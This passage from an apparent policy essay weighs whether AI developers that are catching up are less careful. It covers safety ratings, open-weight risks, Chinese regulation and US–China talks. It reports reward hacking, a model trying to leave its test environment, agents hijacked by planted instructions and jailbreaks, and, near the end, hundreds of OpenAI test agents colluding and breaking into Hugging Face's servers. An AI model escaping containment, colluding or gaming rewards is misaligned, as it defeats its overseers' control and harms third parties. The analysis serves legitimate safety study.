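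SaferAI's ratings from an earlier period point the other way. Meta, a follower, rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in July 2025, according to MLex, while two of the leaders, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, scored lower than they had in October 2024. The gap between them therefore narrowed, at least on paper.

Meta kept improving in the index on testing, documents and disclosure, but its record of harm got worse. Compared with its grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), by the summer Meta had risen from D to D+ in Risk Assessment and Governance, from D+ to C- in Safety Frameworks and from D- to D+ in Information Sharing. In Current Harms it dropped from D+ to D-, after a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety and incidents with sexual chatbots.

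Meta nonetheless fits the premise poorly, because its preparation for catastrophic risks improved during these months while it was catching up with the leaders in capability. The experts noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. If new managers can make a follower more careful within a year, its caution must depend on more than its rank in the race.

### Mistral and xAI

Mistral and xAI have the weakest safety records among the Western companies, but Mistral matters much less to the urgency argument. The institute's experts thought Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risks, which its leaders consistently play down. It has no safety framework and did badly on the standard safety tests. This would be alarming if Mistral were about to build AI capable of a pivotal act, but it is behind the frontier, and the institute included it in the index partly to have a European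 company. Its attitude will matter more if it gets closer to the frontier.

xAI, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports is now called SpaceXAI, is a more serious case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, after the leading companies had already published a good deal of safety research, and it has never been short of money. Poverty and ignorance therefore can't explain its record. When SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, it judged xAI the worst of the companies it reviewed, as Chow (2024) reported in *TIME*. xAI has since produced a safety framework and some test results. But its report on Grok 4.1 assigns the model no level of risk, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a worrying result to a decision about release.

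The experts also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no data on whether Grok could automate AI research, and nobody at the company with defined authority to stop a release. They cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale and that people had used it to undress others, including minors, in photographs. Musk's warnings about AI did not change their view. He supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, but his company has stayed largely silent on regulation.

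xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh may look like evidence that a developer grows careless as it struggles to keep up. The domain grades suggest a duller explanation for much of it. About three quarters of the drop came from Governance, where xAI went from D to F, and Information Sharing, where it went from C to D. Both depend heavily on what a company reveals, and in 2026 xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Its grade for Current Harms was an F in both editions. xAI was therefore already doing badly in December 2025, and the summer score shows more clearly that it had become less open than that it had become less safe.

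Grok 4.7's high rate of reward hacking is harder to explain by secrecy. Together with the reported image abuse, it makes xAI the clearest case of a follower that has the means to be careful and doesn't use them. But one such company supports a narrower response than the one proposed in the urgency argument. xAI is an American company that sells its models openly, so a leader worried about xAI can ask legislators for binding rules on testing and release long before it considers acting against every developer in the world.

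## Open-weight developers

A regulator can order a company to withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous, because the copies are normally all on the company's own servers. This no longer works once a developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. People download that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot change or delete their copies.

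A closed developer can also screen its customers, watch for misuse and run separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can leave those programs out. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

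Once a model's weights are released, the developer's caution no longer protects anyone by itself. Much then depends on the people who can run the model, and there may be a great many of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

With that many users, even tiny individual risks add up. If 10,000 users each independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent, by the same formula as for several followers. With 100,000 users, it would be about 63 percent.

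### Misuse and misalignment

Those figures are invented, and the assumption of independence fits misuse much better than misalignment. Whether somebody uses a model to build a weapon depends on that user's intentions and skill, which vary. But a model's tendency to pursue goals of its own depends mainly on its training, and every unaltered copy has the same weights. The first few copies of a badly misaligned model may be enough for a disaster, while even the ten-thousandth copy of a well-aligned one adds little risk of this kind. The developer's care before release therefore matters most for misalignment, although users who retrain their copies could introduce new faults.

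The urgency argument is about misaligned AI, but most of the evidence on open models is about misuse. Casper and colleagues' main example of actual harm is image generators that people have modified to make sexual images of children. Tests of open models tend to measure how much the models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These tests show how well safeguards survive release and how seriously a developer takes danger in general, but not whether a model would act against the people running it.

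Some evidence does bear on misalignment. Gray Swan found that several open-weight models were among the worst for reward hacking. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that Mistral Large 4, announced by the French company in October 2026, tried to go beyond its testing environment. A Mistral vice president said that the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. The most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models have done similar things in tests, but once a company publishes the weights of such a model, every user has to contain it.

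### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models had usually tested the version they were about to release, with its refusals intact. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous other people could make it. They trained private versions to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

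The refusals almost disappeared, with no loss of general ability. The researchers then compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two models scored about the same on four tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

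According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also checked whether gpt-oss would add much to what was already available and found that on most biology tests another open model scored at or near its level.

Comparing a new model with existing open models is reasonable for a single release, but it ties each developer's standard to what others have already published. Several companies could each release a model only slightly more capable than the last, and together reach a dangerous level without any of them taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. This is one way careless followers could lower a leader's standards.

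The researchers left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that category. Self-improvement is the third kind of dangerous ability that OpenAI tracks and probably the one closest to loss of control, so the study is evidence of care about misuse but little evidence about misalignment. It gives the premise some support, since OpenAI is one of the leaders and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But Casper and colleagues' examples come from 2025, so the finding may not hold for 2026 models. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by being careful, because the model it published was weaker than the ones it sold.

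### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For the strictest version, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Their filtering methods took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

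The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, but equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards had withstood.

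O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much, because an attacker who can manage a hundred can probably manage thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable text may be harder to obtain. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information it is given, for example from a web search. No defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

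OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the idea. It roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research since then and concluded that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. Filtering may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. They added that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare.

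The main limitation for the urgency argument is that filtering seems to remove knowledge without changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues report that other teams' models trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They guess that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents, while a general tendency doesn't depend on any particular document. Misalignment is a tendency in this sense, so a filtered model might be just as likely to pursue unintended goals, although it would lack some of the knowledge needed to do harm.

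### What the 2026 releases disclosed

Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index in July, did more testing for Large 4 than its earlier record suggested. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that cybersecurity companies, trusted partners and state institutions tried to break a version with fewer restrictions and greater cyber abilities. Meanwhile, the public could use a preview on servers, and the weights were due on 27 October. This resembles the staged release that Casper and colleagues recommend, in which a developer widens access gradually and can still reverse its decision.

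It is less clear whether Mistral would have changed its mind, because it announced the release date before the tests were complete. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes the company as saying that part of the model's training was still running and that it expected large improvements within weeks. If Mistral released a later version than the one its partners had tested, the partners' results could understate the danger. The testing also focused mostly on cyber misuse. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American AI executives' warnings about a threat to humanity as self-serving, so he presumably saw little reason to delay a release over misalignment.

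Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer, a small open model from August 2026, against its safety framework for open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). For the much larger Muse Spark Open, Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta added safety training to prepare the model for use without the controls on Meta's own services. This training should protect ordinary users, but the gpt-oss results suggest that a determined attacker could undo it.

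Meta's most effective precaution may be keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. The Indian Express writes that the company had turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In Meta's case, falling behind led to fewer irreversible releases, the opposite of what one would expect if developers who are catching up were less careful.

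At least five Chinese open models scored higher than Mistral's in independent tests of overall ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives scores on Artificial Analysis's general index of 46 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 38 for the Mistral preview. MiMo also scored 56 on the firm's cyber index, the same as xAI's Grok 4.7. These scores measure what the models can do for anyone who downloads them, but they aren't evidence of what Xiaomi and Moonshot tested before release or whether either company was careful.

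### Openness as a safety measure

Supporters of open release don't consider it careless. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay published with Muse Glimmer that the public is safer with access to advanced AI than with a few large companies controlling it, according to a summary in *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026). On this view, a company that keeps powerful AI to itself is a danger even if its model does exactly what the company wants.

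They also argue that outsiders can examine an open model without its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues, who worry about open release, agree that this is a benefit. They note that independent researchers could do safety research on DeepSeek's R1, then a near-frontier model, because its weights were public.

Mistral also argues that open-weight models help defenders, because proving that a security flaw is real is often the first step in repairing it, and closed models tend to refuse that work. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. An organisation that depends on a closed model could also lose access during an attack. Defenders have good reasons to want an open-weight model, but attackers will want one for the same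 reasons, and Cybench scores don't measure which side gains more.

The argument about power is the strongest reply to the urgency argument, because a pivotal act would give one developer more power over everyone else than any company has now. But if nobody knows how to align a system, releasing it widely doesn't make it safer and lets more people run something none of them can control. Open release also spreads power less than its supporters hope if companies like Meta publish their second-best model and keep the best one.

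### Whether inspection leads to fixes

Inspecting an open model can reveal how to improve the next one, but it does much less for the model already published, because a corrected version helps only the people who install it. Most users of ordinary open-source software want a security fix because the flaw puts them at risk. But someone who wants a model to help with an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses.

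Users have a better incentive to replace a misaligned model, since almost nobody wants an AI that works against them. People who believed a warning would probably switch to a corrected model. But some wouldn't hear or believe the warning, and if the system were dangerous enough, a few remaining copies could be too many. Casper and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell who is running an open model or how they have changed it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, has trouble even identifying the ones that break its rules.

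GPT-4o is a difficult example for defenders of openness, because outsiders found the fault without having the weights, and OpenAI could then correct it for every user at once. Outsiders would probably need the weights to find a better-hidden fault, such as a goal that a model conceals during tests, but a developer could give trusted researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

Published weights alone don't let outsiders check everything. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores Mistral 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data, and quotes the company as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Outsiders therefore can't verify what Mistral left out of the data. Casper and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

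### Who can build an open frontier model

The strongest open models come from companies with a great deal of money. Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest funding round and trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that made those models with Britain's AISI, relied partly on donated chips. The comparison exaggerates the gap between a nonprofit and the frontier, because EleutherAI's researchers weren't trying to match the best models and stopped training early to save computing power for their experiments. Even so, nothing suggests that a group without large funds could build a model like Kimi K3.

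Such a group can still alter and run what a company publishes. Yudkowsky's example of an open-source group that destroys the world a year after the leader could have done so is therefore plausible mainly if some company first gives that group the weights. This makes the danger easier to prevent than it sounds, because although an open model may have thousands or millions of users, only a handful of companies decide whether to publish one, and a leader or a government can try to influence them beforehand. In the Tom's Hardware comparison, all the leading open models come from five companies. Four of these are Chinese, so an American leader would have to do much of this persuading abroad.

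## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

Some American arguments for haste assume that China is bound to be reckless, in which case trying to persuade Chinese companies to be careful would make little sense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, so a country only months ahead could gain a decisive military advantage. In the scenario that worries him most, China steals the parameters of an American model just before this happens. The theft would erase the American lead, and the Chinese Communist Party might then race as fast as it could and skip precautions that a responsible American project would take.

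Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears a Chinese lead for a different reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he worries that governments could use AI to seize or entrench power, and he ranks China first among them because it combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He treats AI that escapes its developers' control as a separate problem for every developer, including his own company. He wants to deny China advanced chips, partly to give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

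### Misuse and loss of control

The fear that a government will misuse AI is easy to confuse with the fear that it will lose control of it. A government could use AI to crush dissent while keeping firm control of it, and a well-intentioned government could lose control of its AI by rushing. The premise that developers who catch up will be less careful concerns only loss of control. Amodei's worry about China is mostly about misuse, and Aschenbrenner worries about both.

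Someone who fears Chinese misuse may still conclude that the leader should hurry. If they think a world under Chinese superintelligence would be almost as bad as extinction, they may accept a large risk of extinction to prevent it. This attitude is enmity, which in the race models makes the leader less careful, however careful China is.

A ruling party that wants to use AI to strengthen its grip on power has a strong reason to avoid AI that nobody can control, but it may still fail to do so. Sagan's account of nuclear organisations suggests that subordinates who fear blame will hide near misses, and they have more to fear in an autocracy. An official may also gamble for political reasons, as Marshal Nie did with his live warhead.

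Aschenbrenner expects China to skip precautions because he thinks a few months' lead would be decisive. That incentive has little to do with Chinese institutions and affects the United States too. He accepts this, since he says the American margin for safety would disappear in the same race. He also says that American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that China could easily take them, so his scenario depends on the leader being careless first.

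### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The American government has tested several Chinese models. The best known of these tests, from September 2025, was by CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises it. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

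In one security test, models working as agents on a user's task came across instructions that an attacker had planted. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. The agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details, all in a simulation. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

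These large differences suggest that DeepSeek put much less work into resisting misuse. They are weaker evidence about misalignment, since a hijacked agent is out of its user's control only because another person has taken over. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, on which models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia all did badly, comes closer to measuring misalignment.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, more than two months before GPT-5, and some of OpenAI's older models also did badly on dangerous requests that summer. DeepSeek may have closed that part of the gap since then, but only repeating the same tests on newer models could show this.

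CAISI's later evaluations have mostly measured ability. NIST describes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These results help measure the lead, but they don't show whether DeepSeek would delay a dangerous model.

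Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave outsiders only eleven days to find a serious danger before the release became irreversible, though Moonshot itself may have tested the model for much longer.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is a rival of China's and has a stake in the results. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* reports that when the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The evaluation also covered politics, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

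This is a stronger reason to scrutinize CAISI's choice of tests and comparison models than to doubt its numbers. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run similar tests. Gray Swan, which is also American but whose business is security rather than foreign policy, later found the same kind of weakness in a Moonshot model.

### Chinese companies without safety frameworks

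Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published safety frameworks in June 2026, and the weakness of their models cannot explain this. If DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind in April 2026, it was about as capable as the best American models of August 2025. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each had a framework for more than a year. On that estimate, DeepSeek had made fewer public commitments than the leaders had at the same level of capability.

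Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, but Z.ai didn't keep that promise. Neither did the French developer Mistral, so the failure isn't unique to Chinese developers.

Of the three, only Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked about whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. The institute considers Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credits it with some useful measures for responding to incidents and limiting the dangers of internal use. It also credits Alibaba with saying more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But the institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of the three.

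The institute's experts objected most strongly to the companies' plans for very advanced AI. Those plans amount to following government guidance, which the experts called "complete passivity". They also thought the companies' grades owed more to Chinese regulation than to company leadership. If they are right, how careful these companies will be with dangerous AI depends largely on what the Chinese state demands of them.

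### What Chinese rules cover

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. On paper, these rules give Chinese regulators more power to keep a chatbot off the market than the American state laws give state regulators.

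The 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* sets out what the assessment involves. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When it tests the model on a sample of 1,000 or more, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. It does not include an AI escaping its developer's control. The standard mentions in passing that AI might one day deceive people or copy itself, but it requires no test for either.

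The Interim Measures also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. This is a serious gap for the urgency argument, because a misaligned system could cause a disaster while only its developer was using it. The exemption could also matter for open-weight models, which foreigners can download without using a Chinese service.

The binding rules, then, are mostly about content. A company can pass by showing that its model rarely gives politically or socially unacceptable answers, even if the model is badly misaligned. DeepSeek's models, for example, reflected the party's line far more often than their American rivals did, so the company had evidently paid some attention to political content. Yet its R1-0528 model complied with almost every malicious request under a simple jailbreak.

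Even so, enforcing rules about content gives the state experience and staff that it could use for other purposes. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote in *TIME* in August 2025 that Chinese regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. The state could also remove products over dangerous test results, as it does over content, if it decided to look for such results.

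There are signs that the Chinese state has started to consider the question. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which technical bodies published under the direction of the country's internet regulator in September 2025, gives much more space to catastrophic risks than the standard does. It warns that AI could escape human control or spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is voluntary guidance, and it does not name a level of capability at which a developer would have to stop.

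### A Chinese framework with red lines

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' policies is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, after which a developer needs stronger safeguards and should release the model only under controlled conditions. A red line marks a danger that the developer should not accept. If a model crosses it, the developer should suspend the model until the risk is lower.

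The same month, the laboratory published results for a range of recent models. Several of the seven areas tested directly concerned loss of control, namely whether a model deceives and schemes, copies itself, colludes with other models or could carry out AI research without supervision. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research. Most also stayed below the yellow line for scheming and self-replication, though some reasoning models did not. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

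These results show that some people in China take loss of control seriously. The laboratory tested for scheming and self-replication in mid-2025, when Chinese companies were still months behind the leaders. However, it does not build the strongest Chinese models. The framework restrains only developers that adopt it, and a year later Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published neither it nor one of their own.

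Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) finds that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in about a year. This is good evidence of growing skill in safety research, which a developer that is catching up needs even if it is willing to delay a release. It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers are willing to delay, because many of the papers come from universities and other institutes that have no say over when a company releases its model.

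DeepSeek has published some safety tests as well. In a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, its researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and better with the filters used on DeepSeek's own service. Someone who downloads R1 does not have to use those filters. The researchers also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content.

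This evidence gives some support to the premise that companies catching up will be less careful. The leading Chinese developers do less testing and make fewer commitments, at least in public, than the American leaders did at a similar level of capability. The evidence gives much less support to the view that the Chinese state would be careless. The state has shown that it will delay AI products for its own reasons, and its guidance now includes loss of control among those reasons. Nobody outside the government knows whether it would hold back a model if that meant losing ground to the United States.

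### How China describes American caution

In an essay in *TIME*, Tse disputes the reasoning, which he says exists in American policy and technology circles, that the United States need not care about AI safety because China doesn't. He argues that Americans are using China's supposed lack of caution to excuse their own. He points out that President Xi Jinping warned of unprecedented risks from AI at a meeting of the party's leadership in April 2025, and that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.

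Tse has a stake in this argument, since Concordia AI promotes cooperation between the two countries. His examples are mostly of what the state has said and written. But he can also cite American officials. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. That week, Trump told a meeting at the same summit that people must be careful with the technology, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

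China's calls for restraint do not show that it is more careful, because a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. The leader has the opposite interest and gains by describing its rival as dangerous. The day after the summit, for example, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Yet the most prominent attacks of 2026 involved American systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

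Gusterson's objection to a nuclear double standard applies to claims like Bessent's. It has less force against criticism of missing safety frameworks, because the AI Safety Index also gave failing grades to an American and a French company.

### The US–China dialogue

If China's government can be persuaded to guard against loss of control, an American leader has an alternative to acting alone. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said then that one purpose was to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That aim is hard to reconcile with the release of open-weight models by companies in both countries.

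The first session was in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly the same, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

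The channel could prevent a disaster that begins when one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agents escape a test and break into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them, much as a missile test during the Cuban crisis could have looked like the start of a war. A quick explanation through the channel would help if the officials believed it.

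Before the American government could warn China about an AI incident, it would have to know what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

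The Straits Times reports that before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Those methods would be very useful to a Chinese developer that is willing to delay a release but doesn't know how to find a hidden fault, though not to one that regards testing as a formality.

Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. But China's foreign ministry mentioned only human control of AI in general, with no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.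 Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Such an understanding could limit the harm from a misaligned system by keeping some weapons out of its reach. It does not require either country to test a system before running it, or to wait if the tests go badly.

The governments scheduled a second session of the dialogue for 27 November, as *United Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported beforehand. They do not appear to have announced any result from it by early December. By then, the process had publicly produced a plan for an incident channel, a loosely worded understanding about weapons and an intention to compare tests.

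Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both comments fit the race models, in which restraint depends on the size of the lead.

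The dialogue also depends on parts of the relationship unrelated to safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Such limits may lengthen the American lead, but China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them. The trade truce under which the AI talks have taken place expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

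A failure of the talks would also affect how careful American companies are. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company has offered to go first, and the talks have not publicly addressed a joint pause.

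## How careful the leading developers have been

In the urgency argument, the leader would use an unverified system on everyone's behalf. To be fit to do that, it would have to meet some fixed standard of care, not just be more careful than xAI or Z.ai. Yudkowsky has proposed such a standard.

### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, answers an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. He wrote the document in November 2017 and published it in 2022. He thinks an adequate project needs six things:

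- Trustworthy command. Everyone with legal or practical control of the project, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is.
- Research closure. The project can keep its discoveries within a trusted group.
- Strong operational security. A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort, and the code runs on machines cut off from outside networks.
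- Common good commitment. The leaders and staff have a credible commitment to everyone's welfare, now and in the long run.
- Alignment mindset. Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard, and the technical lead can invent new safety measures and has the power to impose them.
- Resources. The project has the people, computing power and private insights to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

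He describes several levels for each requirement, starting with "token", which for security means that random people can't wander through the building. But he tends to count anything below adequate as a failure.

The last requirement, a year's lead, comes close to the premise that followers will be less careful. Yudkowsky wants that lead because he expects that for at least a year the project won't be able to use its AGI safely to stop others, while anyone who removed the safeguards could destroy the world with it. He thinks that if several governments stole the code during that time, at least one would misjudge the danger and all would fear each other.

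He judged that none of the projects of 2017 qualified, and that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join". He considered DeepMind the strongest candidate on resources. He thought OpenAI did better safety research but was further behind on several of the six requirements, and that both were at the very bottom on alignment mindset.

He wrote that verdict before Anthropic existed. His test for alignment mindset is hard for others to apply, because he thought that a new project could pass it only by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible exception. Other requirements, such as a year's lead, are easier to check. By Epoch AI's index, no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, so today's leaders all fail that requirement, however conscientious they are.

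### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about security and alignment mindset in 2026 is a failure at OpenAI. In July, AI agents the company was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test measured how well several models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had given the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have and had intended them to work without internet access.

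Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

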